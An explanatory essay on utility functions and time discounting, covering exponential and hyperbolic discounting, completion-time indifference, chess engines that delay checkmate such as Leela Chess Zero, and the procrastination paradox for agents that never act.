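# How an AI's utility function can approximate human preferences and still differ from them, including about time

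## Preferences, utility functions and time discounting

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent with that function prefers the outcomes with higher numbers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want. AI designers also write or train them to stand in for human preferences, and the AI acts on the result. The human preferences the designers hope to capture are the target preferences, and the function the AI acts on is the proxy utility function. The two can agree on nearly every choice anyone thinks to check and still differ on others. One such difference concerns time, because people mostly want good things soon, while the proxy utility function may value them almost as highly when they come later.

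Suppose an AI whose task is to cure a disease discounts the future by 0.1 percent a year, so that a cure fifty years from now counts for about 95 percent as much as a cure today. Whether the cure comes this year or in fifty years matters enormously to the patients. The AI's discount rate suggests that it would give up very little to have the cure earlier, but it might give up more if its utility function also counts what happens to the patients in the meantime.

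### What the numbers mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds a utility function from a person's preferences among three holidays. The person likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking, but they don't show how far apart the holidays are in the person's preferences. We can measure this by offering a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raising the chance of Cardiff until the person finds the gamble exactly as attractive as Bangkok for certain. If this happens at a chance of three quarters, then on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The gamble's expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is also 0.75.

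In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure succeeds for all gambles at once. An agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
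- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every gain.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them as it was.

The scale and zero point of the resulting numbers are arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 describe the holidaymaker just as well as 0, 0.75 and 1. Comparing an AI's numbers directly with a person's therefore does not show how closely their utility functions match. Putting both on a common scale requires further assumptions. Without those assumptions, the functions can be compared only by the choices they imply.

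People do not always meet these conditions. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice in both cases. No utility function over the money prizes reproduces both preferences, and plenty of people who hold them see nothing to correct. Some of the gap between human preferences and any utility function therefore exists before anyone builds an AI.

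Utility measures how strongly an agent pursues one outcome relative to others. As Arbital's *Utility function* explains, an agent that picks chocolate ice cream is pursuing the ice cream, not a feeling or substance called utility. The agent doesn't need to store the numbers anywhere. If vanilla has utility 5 and no ice cream has utility 0, an agent with utility 8 for chocolate and an agent with 8.1 will make the same choices across many gambles.

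According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, whereas the "revealed preference" view popular in economics identifies it with the choices themselves or with dispositions to choose. The second definition is easier to apply to an AI because it doesn't require deciding whether the system makes judgements.

### Rewards added up over time

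An outcome can be a whole history of the world, and a single number for each history is unwieldy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, designers give out the utility in instalments. A reward function assigns one number to each step of behaviour. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

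G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. A γ of 1 means no discounting.

Suppose one policy earns a single reward of 3 immediately, while another earns nothing for two steps and then a single reward of 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second policy is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and is the better choice, but with γ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the first is better. An AI could therefore have people's reward function exactly right and still choose differently from them, only because its γ differs from theirs.

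Economists have used the same formula since 1937, when Paul Samuelson proposed it for consumption over a lifetime. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) note in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that Samuelson himself called it arbitrary to suppose that people behave this way. Because the formula adds up the discounted utility from each period, it cannot represent a preference for a steady life over a turbulent one with the same total. If the utility in each period also depends only on what the person consumes in that period, eating Italian food last night cannot affect tonight's choice between Italian and Thai.

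*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a walker who must follow a cliff forever along one of three paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. If rewards are chosen to fit the high path and the routes with jumps, the low path gets a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order, and no fixed discount factor corrects this. Yet the walker's preferences meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for having a utility function. A utility function can therefore represent some preferences that a sum of rewards with a fixed discount factor cannot. The paper also argues more broadly that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor suits human preferences in general.

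### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight γ^t, so each further step of delay reduces the weight by the same fraction. The equivalent discount rate per unit of time is ρ, where γ = e^(−ρ). The AI in the opening example has γ = 0.999, so its ρ is about 0.001 per year. Hyperbolic discounting gives the reward the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience, and the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

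| Delay (steps) | Exponential, γ = 0.999 | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.590 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.349 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.00003 | 0.010 |

Rewards at short delays have much less weight in the hyperbolic column than in the γ = 0.9 column, but rewards delayed by more than about 33 steps have more. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe the same curve by the factor that each extra step of delay applies to a reward's weight, which is 1/2 for the first step and 10/11 for the step from delay 9 to delay 10.

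Hyperbolic discounting produces preference reversals. A person may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With the hyperbolic weights from the table, counting in days, the immediate $100 is worth 100 and tomorrow's $110 only 55. If both are delayed by thirty days, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the first pair at 100 and 99 and the second at 4.24 and 4.20. The delay shrinks both values in the same proportion, so their order can't change. Frederick and colleagues report that when researchers fit curves to people's answers, the hyperbolic form fits better than the exponential one.

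The person in that example has not changed their mind, because they state both preferences on the same day. To predict a change of mind, one must assume that thirty days later the person will discount in the same way from the new present. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* emphasizes that this is a further assumption, and notes that it failed for a substantial number of subjects in the few experiments that brought people back to choose again. Designers can make the assumption true of an artificial agent by giving it a hyperbolic formula that always measures delay from the current step, and the agent will then reverse its preference.

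*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of such an agent, with the same k = 1. The agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). It can also go home (0) instead of buying or exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

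An agent is time consistent if it never reverses a preference between two future options merely because time has passed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called this property consistency and showed that, when the weight of a date depends only on its distance from the present, only exponential discounting guarantees it. For example, a person planning in 1956 compares 1957 with 1958 using the weights for delays of one and two years. In 1957, the same person compares those years using the weights for delays of zero and one. The person is certain to keep the original plan, whatever it was, only if the ratio between the two weights is the same in both comparisons. Applied to every pair of dates, this requires each weight to be a constant multiple of the one before, which is exponential discounting.

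The result covers only discounting by distance from the present, but a person may also care about calendar dates, as Strotz did about champagne on his birthday. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved more generally that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses later are its original weights multiplied by some constant. An agent that weights every year up to 2060 equally and ignores everything afterwards is therefore time-consistent, although its discounting is not exponential. It would be inconsistent if it instead always looked ten years ahead of the present. An agent that applies the same discount rate to all future years will also revise its plans if that rate changes, for example from 2 percent this year to 5 percent next year.

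Strotz's result also doesn't determine how patient an agent should be. A γ of 0.999 is as consistent as a γ of 0.5, and so is no discounting (ρ = 0). A designer who chooses exponential discounting for consistency gives up the curve that fits people best and still has to justify the rate.

### Other reasons to want things sooner

Someone who refuses to wait a year for an extra $10 may doubt that the money will come. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, which is the preference for having the same utility sooner. Pure time preference means valuing something less only because it comes later, not because it will be less certain or less useful.

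Risk of loss is the reason for discounting most easily mistaken for pure time preference. An agent may face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the payoff, or the agent itself, is lost. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent discounts exponentially with factor γ if it dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens after its death. With a 1 percent chance of death each year, such an agent gives a reward ten years away a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, without any pure time preference. While the hazard lasts, an observer can't use choices alone to distinguish this agent from one that faces no danger and discounts by 1 percent a year out of impatience. If the danger goes away, only the impatient agent keeps discounting.

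Interest is one reason to prefer getting money sooner. If a bank account pays 5 percent, $100 today becomes $105 in a year, so anyone with such an account should take $100 now over $104 in a year, however patient they are.

People also expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will do them less good. Economists who set discount rates for public projects keep this apart from pure time preference with the Ramsey equation, which Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, explains at length:

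r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In Greaves's comparison of published figures, a 2005 French government report set δ at zero and both η and g at 2, which gave a discount rate of 4 percent a year. The economist William Nordhaus used the same η and g with a δ of 1 percent, which gave 5 percent. The two rates are similar, though the French one includes no pure time preference. The overall discount rate of a person or government is therefore poor evidence of how much they mind delay itself, and an AI with a discount rate of zero could still have reasons to hurry.

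### Where current AI systems come in

None of this requires an AI system to contain a utility function. Developers train today's language models to predict text, then adjust them using human ratings of their answers and automatic rewards, for example for writing a program that passes its tests. The rewards are part of the training procedure. The trained model is an enormous set of numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs, and nobody can point to the parameter that holds the value of a cure or the weight given to next year.

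The discount factor used in training is also a weak guide to how the trained system values the future. Moghimi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning work typically treats γ as a fixed or tunable setting, with little thought for its effect on the resulting policy. Engineers have practical reasons to set it below 1, since discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards and training can become slow and unstable when γ is close to 1. They may choose a γ of 0.99 only to help training converge, so it would be a mistake to assume that the finished system trades the present against the future at that rate.

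Researchers who want a utility function for such a model usually have to estimate one. They give the model many choices and look for utility values that reproduce as many of its answers as possible. No set of values will fit every answer if the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if its answers change with the wording of the question.

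## When an agent that barely discounts does not care when it finishes

An agent that barely discounts has almost no preference about when it finishes a task if all the value comes once, on completion, and waiting does no harm and carries no risk. If the finished task instead yields something every year, each year of delay loses roughly a year's yield, however small the discount rate is. The urgency of curing the disease for the AI with the 0.1 percent discount rate therefore depends on whether its utility function counts the cure as one event or counts the people who are ill each year.

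### Four kinds of payoff

Let T be the number of years until the agent finishes and ρ its discount rate, so value received at time t has weight e^(−ρt). Assume for now that the agent is certain to succeed and chooses only T.

A single payoff B arrives at T, so finishing then is worth

V(T) = B·e^(−ρT)

With ρ = 0.001, a ten-year delay multiplies the payoff B by e^(−0.01), or about 0.990, so the agent loses about 1 percent of B. When ρT is small, the loss is close to ρT·B, so an agent with half the discount rate loses about half as much. As ρ approaches zero, V(T) approaches B for every finishing date, and at ρ = 0 the agent is indifferent to when it finishes.

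Now suppose the finished task yields a flow payoff of b per year, which ends in year H no matter when it began. A power station whose licence expires on a fixed date is an example. Adding up the discounted flow from T to H gives

V(T) = b·(e^(−ρT) − e^(−ρH))/ρ

If the flow ends in year 100, finishing today is worth 95.16b and finishing in ten years is worth 85.21b, a loss of about 10.5 percent. As ρ goes to zero, V(T) approaches b·(H − T), so the agent counts the years of flow it will get. Finishing in ten years then gives it 90 years instead of 100, still a loss of 10 percent.

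The two cases differ because the agent loses about ρB from the first year of delay with the single payoff, but about b with the flow. The first loss shrinks to zero as the discount rate ρ does, while ρ hardly affects the second.

If the flow never ends, the second term disappears:

V(T) = b·e^(−ρT)/ρ

Finishing today is then worth 1,000b, and finishing in ten years 990.05b. The agent loses 9.95b, the same amount as before, but this is now 1 percent of the total. As ρ shrinks further, the percentage goes to zero while the amount rises towards 10b, or ten years of flow. The agent would give up as much as 9.95 years' worth of flow to avoid the delay. But because the delay loses only 1 percent of the total, the agent would also accept it to raise its chance of getting the flow at all from 98 to 99 percent.

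At exactly ρ = 0, the endless flow has an infinite total no matter when it starts, so we can no longer rank the two dates by their totals. Economists sometimes compare running totals instead. From year ten onwards, the running total is 10b higher if the agent finishes today than if it finishes in year ten, so by this comparison it should still finish sooner.

The last case is a single payoff B with a running cost of c per year until the agent finishes:

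V(T) = B·e^(−ρT) − c·(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ

For a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 a year until the task is done, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of the prize to 99.0 and adds costs with a present value of 9.95. The total falls from 100 to about 89, a loss of 11 percent. With no discounting, the value is B − cT, or 90. The cost could be electricity, salaries, or a harm that continues until the task is done. Ending a cost of 1 a year is worth as much as starting a benefit of 1 a year, so an agent whose utility function counts each year of illness as a cost has the same reason to hurry as one that counts each year of health as a benefit.

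This is what a ten-year delay costs in each case, with a 5 percent discount rate for comparison:

| Payoff | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1% a year | ρ = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single payoff | 0% | 1.0% | 39.3% |
| Flow ending in year 100 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 39.6% |
| Endless flow | 10 years of flow | 1.0% (9.95 years of flow) | 39.3% (7.87 years of flow) |
| Prize of 100, cost of 1 a year | 10.0% | 10.9% | 47.2% |

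In the endless-flow row, the patient agent loses more years' worth of flow than the impatient one because it gives nearly full weight to each of the ten lost years. Lowering an agent's discount rate means it will give up less to get a single payoff earlier, but slightly more to have a flow start earlier.

### Trading delay for a better chance of success

An AI that waits ten years may be able to test its cure more thoroughly. Suppose that a delay of D years raises its chance of success from p to q. With a single payoff, trying now is worth p·B and trying later is worth q·B·e^(−ρD), so the agent should wait if

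q/p > e^(ρD)

Whether a delay is worthwhile does not depend on the size of the payoff. To justify a ten-year delay, the chance of success must rise by a factor of 1.01 if the annual discount rate is 0.1 percent, and by a factor of 1.65 if it is 5 percent. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the same condition for a reward that grows during the wait. The ratio of the later reward to the earlier one must exceed the exponential of the discount rate added up over the delay.

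An agent with a 60 percent chance of success today would therefore wait ten years to raise that chance to 60.6 percent if it discounts at 0.1 percent a year. If it discounts at 5 percent, it would wait only if its chance rose to at least 98.9 percent. If its chance today were 61 percent, the 5 percent discounter would not wait even for certain success, because success in ten years would be worth only 60.7 percent of the same payoff today. The 0.1 percent discounter would refuse to wait for certain success only if its chance today were above 99 percent.

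The formula also implies that an agent would wait at most ln(q/p)/ρ years to raise its chance of success from p to q. An agent with a 5 percent discount rate would wait almost 14 years to go from a 50 percent chance to a 99 percent chance, while one with a 0.1 percent rate would wait up to 683 years. Both agents want the same thing and agree on the odds, but hardly any patient would accept the plan of the agent with the lower rate.

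The increase in the chance of success needed to make up for a delay depends on the kind of payoff. Suppose an agent has a discount rate of 0.1 percent and an 80 percent chance of success today. For a single payoff or an endless flow, it would accept a ten-year delay that raised its chance to 80.8 percent. For the flow that ends in year 100, it would need 89.3 percent, because the delay permanently removes a tenth of the years. For the prize of 100 with a running cost of 1 a year, it would need 90.9 percent, because it incurs the cost during the wait whether or not it succeeds.

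An endless flow of yearly benefits gives the agent a reason to hurry, but a small improvement in the odds of securing that flow outweighs ten years of lost benefits.

### Exact and near indifference

If an agent doesn't discount, receives a single payoff and faces no costs or risks, every finishing date has the same value to it. Its choice of date then depends on something other than its utility function, such as the order in which the program lists its options or a random number. An agent with completion-time indifference in this exact sense may just as well finish at once as delay.

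Any other consideration will break such a tie, in either direction. If running the computer costs a cent a year, the agent finishes as soon as it can. If one more check of its work has the slightest value, it keeps checking. Someone who knows only that the agent is indifferent about time can't predict which it will do.

An agent that discounts by 0.1 percent a year still slightly prefers to finish sooner. One day of delay reduces the value of a single payoff by about 0.0003 percent, so an agent that always takes the option with the highest value will finish a day earlier if nothing else differs. Its near indifference appears only when finishing earlier means giving something up. It will put off the task for a year in return for anything worth more than 0.1 percent of the payoff. People who watched it work only when it had nothing to gain from delay might wrongly conclude that it shared their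 sense of urgency.

### Why the discount rate does not settle the matter

An agent with a low discount rate can still care when it finishes, as in the cases with flow payoffs and a running cost. A risk of losing the payoff also gives it a reason to hurry. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year and ρ at 0.1 percent, a ten-year delay reduces the expected present value of a single payoff by 1 − e^(−0.11), or 10.4 percent, compared with 1 percent without that risk.

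A low discount rate is not necessary for this indifference either. An agent might discount at 5 percent a year and have the choice to collect 100 now or let the payoff grow at 5 percent a year, both compounded continuously. In ten years it would collect 164.9, which at its discount rate is worth 100 today. The same is true of every other date, so the agent is indifferent about when it finishes even though it discounts heavily. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the discounted value of a reward rises at the reward's growth rate minus the discount rate. If the two rates are constant and equal, the discounted value stays the same, and if the reward grows any faster, the agent keeps postponing.

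An agent can be indifferent to timing even when the payoff doesn't grow. If it discounts at 5 percent a year, it doesn't care when it gets a fixed prize of 100 as long as it receives 5 a year while it waits, because that income makes up for the discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt describe something similar with losses. Discounting makes a person want to postpone a loss, and dread of waiting for it makes them want to get it over with. In their formula, the person doesn't mind when the loss comes if a year of dread adds the same fraction of the loss as a year of discounting takes off.

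The discount factor may also vary. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* starts from axioms and derives a discount factor that depends on the agent's situation and action, and that can exceed 1 for a while if the agent discounts in the long run. An agent with a factor of 1 for the next twenty years and 0.9 a year after that would be indifferent between getting a single payoff in year five and getting it in year fifteen, but would strongly prefer either to getting it in year thirty.

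An observer who sees an agent accept a ten-year delay can't conclude that its discount rate is low, because the agent may discount heavily but expect the payoff to grow. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that a reward that grows more slowly produces the same choices as a higher discount rate, so an observer could also mistake slow growth for heavy discounting.

### What choices between dated outcomes can reveal

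Even when the observer knows every amount and date exactly, the choices may leave the discount rate undetermined. Suppose the agent only ever chooses between options like $90 now and $100 next year, where each option is one amount on one date. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*, worked out when discounting can represent such preferences. The lecture slides *Intertemporal preferences* give the conditions and a proof. In addition to completeness and transitivity, the preferences must meet four conditions:

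- On any given date, the agent prefers more to less.
- The agent prefers any good outcome sooner, and any bad outcome later.
- Preferences have no sudden jumps as the amounts change slightly.
- Moving both options by the same number of periods leaves the preference between them as it was. Economists call this stationarity.

If an agent meets these conditions, an observer can pick any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 and then find a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher γ^t·u(x).

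The proof starts from the fact that, for every amount x, there is some smaller amount f(x) that the agent finds just as good now as x one period later. Because of stationarity, the same f applies at every date. The observer picks any γ between 0 and 1, say 0.999, and gives the largest amount on offer a utility of 1. If that amount is $100 and f($100) is $90, then $90 gets a utility of 0.999. If f($90) is $81, then $81 gets 0.999², and so on down. Between $90 and $100 the observer can draw any continuous rising curve, and then repeat it in each lower interval, scaled down by γ each time. One period of delay multiplies utility by γ, and so does moving from x to f(x), so the formula reproduces every choice.

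If a person finds any amount next year as good as 90 percent of it today, the simplest description of their preferences is γ = 0.9 with u(x) = x. But γ = 0.999 with u(x) = x^0.0095 fits the same choices. For example, it gives $100 next year a value of 0.999 × 100^0.0095 = 1.0437, and $90 today the same value, 90^0.0095 = 1.0437. In the first description the person discounts by 10 percent a year. In the second they discount by only 0.1 percent, but their utility function is so flat that $100 is barely better than $90. Both descriptions fit every choice between dated sums of money equally well, so "barely discounts" has no meaning if those choices are the only evidence.

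Unlike an agent that barely discounts, an agent with no time preference is indifferent between $100 today and $100 next year. This violates the condition that good outcomes are better sooner, so no γ below 1 fits its choices. Choices between dated outcomes can therefore show whether an agent discounts, but not how much.

Choices that involve chance can fill this gap. We could offer the person a 30 percent chance of $100 today or a higher chance of the same $100 in ten years. Because the prize is the same, its utility cancels out, and the later chance that makes the person indifferent gives the discount rate directly. That chance is 86 percent if γ is 0.9, and only 30.3 percent if γ is 0.999. The flat utility function also makes the odd prediction that the person would sell an even chance of $100 today for much less than a cent.

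This method assumes that the agent maximises expected discounted utility, with one utility function for both risk and delay. Designers who wrote an AI's utility function can read the discount rate from it. Anyone estimating the rate from the AI's choices needs to ask it to choose between gambles, or between payoffs spread over several dates, as well as between one reward now and another later.

### Chess programs in won positions

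Chess is the clearest real example of a single payoff, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In a 2010 online exchange, one participant argued that discounting has no place in chess because the aim is to win, whether that takes 5 moves or 50. Another replied that chess computers do discount, which is why they prefer checkmate in 20 moves to checkmate in 100. The second participant added that such programs value many things besides winning, and that the evaluation function of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 8,000 parts.

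They were describing different utility functions. Under the rules of chess, a win in 5 moves earns the same point as a win in 50, but programmers can make an engine prefer quick wins. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* notes that for tasks that end, rewards are usually added up without discounting. A program that learns chess this way, with a reward only for the result, is exactly indifferent to when it finishes, because it has a single payoff and a zero discount rate. Developers create a similar situation when they reward a language model only at the end of a task.

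The first participant also described a case in which time matters without any discounting. A go player gains 1 for each win, loses 1 for each defeat, and starts a new game as soon as the last one ends. The player wins 70 percent of games when playing slowly, at an hour per game, and 60 percent when playing quickly, at twenty minutes per game. Slow play is better in a single game, with an expected gain of 0.4 against 0.2. Over an hour, though, quick play has an expected gain of 0.6 against 0.4 for slow play, because finishing each game sooner leaves time for more games.

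In a single game, indifference between a quick win and a slow one seems harmless as long as the win is certain. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which it wasn't. The researchers trained neural networks to predict a win percentage for each possible move, using 15 billion examples scored by the strong chess engine Stockfish. The networks chose the move with the highest predicted percentage, without looking ahead, and the largest reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves left instead of its usual score. The researchers converted these reports to 100 percent, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same score in the training data.

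In one game against a human, the smallest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues could force mate in three moves but chose a move that forced it in five. Since it had no memory of its earlier moves, it might then keep switching between winning plans. The researchers report that their program sometimes drew or even lost such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game gets longer. If each move had a 0.5 percent chance of losing the winning position, for example, the program would keep it 98.5 percent of the time over three moves but only 78 percent of the time over fifty.

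The 100 percent label was therefore correct for a player who would never make a mistake afterwards, but it overstated the program's own chances. Even without discounting, a utility function that counted only the result would have favoured the shorter mate if it had taken the program's own errors into account. The researchers worked around the problem without changing the program. When its five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed, they played Stockfish's first choice among them.

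In the same program, a near tie can become an exact one. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the win percentages into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide, so several strong moves could land in the top bin even without a forced mate. If an AI stored the value of a cure this coarsely, with 100 for a cure today and a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, every cure within the next seven years would fall in the top bin. Its utility function would still slightly favor an earlier cure, but the AI would not act on that preference when choosing among those cures.

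*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, an engine trained on positions from the same dataset. SOLIS does look a few moves ahead, but it values a mate in one and a mate in twenty equally, at 1.0, which can lead to needless draws and losses. Searching ahead is of limited help when the values at the end of the search don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one.

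By June 2020, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, had become known for taking a long time to finish games it was winning, which its users called "shuffling" or "trolling". That month, one of them posted a game in which Leela had a crushing position by move 30 and then played on for more than 180 moves before giving checkmate. When the user let Stockfish finish the game from move 31, it gave checkmate on move 52. Some players saw nothing wrong with Leela's behaviour, since the rules give no extra points for a shorter win. Others objected to the wasted computing time, or pointed out that each unnecessary move gives the opponent another chance to find a draw. Leela's training had captured the official aim of the game exactly, but many of its users also wanted it to win quickly.

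The developers responded by adding a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for it that May. The developers hoped the program's search would use the prediction to win in fewer moves. They also planned to use it in training games, so that the network might learn to avoid shuffling even without the prediction.

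The settings in Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* show how weak this preference for speed is. The program scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with a draw at 0. By default, the length of the game affects its choices only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80. A shorter win then gets a bonus that increases with the number of moves saved, up to 0.03, which equals three percentage points of winning chances if the alternative to winning is a draw. The bonus can't make up for a larger loss of winning chances, however many moves a riskier line would save. Exponential discounting has no such limit, because delay keeps shrinking the payoff until almost nothing is left.

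The same mechanism can make Leela much more impatient. In *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* (April 2020), Pfannschmidt suggested test settings with a maximum bonus of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, which would make Leela favour the quickest win whenever possible and shuffle much less.

The evidence that the moves left head helped comes mostly from users' impressions. Richardson, in *Lc0 Game Length*, wrote that it doesn't seem to make Leela stronger but does tend to reduce the trolling, as one would expect from a preference that mostly breaks ties. Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, proposed going further and training Leela to value a mate on move 20 above a mate on move 197. Someone replied that this might help the program discover more tactics, but would be worth little if it reduced the chance of winning. Another participant regretted that the project lacked the measurements to tell whether the moves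 left head had helped.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with perfect play in endgames with three or four pieces, but its measure of accuracy also ignores time. It counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a move that kept a win was correct even if it delayed checkmate. With a modest amount of search, the stronger of the two networks tested made no mistakes in three-piece endgames. With a king and pawn on each side, it made 423 in 4.7 million positions. The paper left for later work how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from checkmate, and how often it would then run into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Under that rule, a program that is indifferent between winning now and winning later can make a series of "correct" moves and still fail to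 win.

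## How patient agents postpone, accumulate and wait

An agent that doesn't discount may never finish a task, even one it values above everything else. This can happen when each delay improves the result slightly. It can also happen when delay improves nothing, because the agent always expects to act later.

### Always one more week of lessons

The go player in the coffee shop, who wins 60 percent of games at three games an hour, can also take lessons. In the original example, a week of lessons lowers utility by 50 units, keeps the player away from the coffee shop for that week, and turns 1 percent of the player's losses into wins. Suppose the player otherwise plays 40 hours a week, forever, for an expected gain of 24 units a week. The first week of lessons then leaves the player 74 units behind, 50 from the lessons and 24 from the missed games. It also turns about half a loss per week into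 a win, which adds 0.96 units a week. After about 77 weeks of play, the extra wins have made up the 74 units, and the player gains from then on.

The player gives up slightly more in the second week of lessons than in the first, because a better player loses more by missing a week, and the second week adds slightly less skill. But the gain from that week, and from every week after it, eventually exceeds the loss. A player who doesn't discount therefore keeps taking lessons and never plays again. Every plan that ends the lessons at some point has the same infinite total, but the plans can still be ranked by their running totals, which always favour one more week of lessons. Yet taking lessons forever is the worst plan, because the player takes the loss every week and never plays to get the gain.

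A player who discounts the future will eventually stop taking lessons. With the same numbers, lessons are no longer worth taking after about 185 weeks at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and after about 566 weeks, or almost eleven years, at 0.1 percent.

Discounting doesn't always help, though. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but requires a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent with an infinite horizon never taps it and maintains it forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 would make the same mistake once the reservoir was large, because it values tapping the doubled reservoir one step later 1.8 times as much as tapping it now. If we ignore the upkeep, only an agent with γ below 0.5 would tap the reservoir at once.

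### The procrastination paradox

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different failure, which he called the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 note. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how the agent might reason. If it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

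An agent with completion-time indifference loses nothing by choosing a late date, but the agent in the procrastination paradox never chooses a date and so gets nothing. As one commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out, the argument links each step to the next but never establishes that anyone eventually presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that departs from a default action, here pressing the button, only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. To prove that doing nothing is just as good, the agent must assume that whatever its future self proves is true. If both use the same formal system, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that this assumption lets the agent prove anything, including that waiting is fine. An agent that reasons in standard set theory can't make this assumption, so it can't justify waiting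 and presses the button. For the same reason, however, it can't approve obviously safe changes to its own program.

One partial solution gives each version of the agent a slightly weaker formal system than the version before. An agent that starts seven levels above the weakest system can then rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares are more hopeful about a solution that uses discounting. If the discount factors for all future steps add up to a finite number, events after a distant enough date can hardly change the total utility. An agent can then compare totals using statements about finitely many steps, and can trust an endless series of successors to prove such statements correctly.

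*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in a model based on probabilities instead of proofs, and passes on a similar suggestion that sufficiently late actions should have only a small effect on utility. In the discussion, a commenter asked whether people would accept the implication that a wonderful civilisation with some finite lifespan would be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Another participant doubted that endless postponement could happen in any real, finite setting.

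### What the repairs do to delay

A common way to avoid infinite totals is to compare the average reward per step in the long run. The go player can then prefer quick games to slow ones, since they yield more reward per hour. But reward received in a finite period doesn't affect the long-run average, so policies that maximise this average ignore transient reward, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A thousand years of delay makes no difference to such an agent, even if the payoff is a flow. The go player's lessons remain a problem too, because each week of them raises the long-run average. If the teacher had only a hundred lessons to give, the player would take all hundred.

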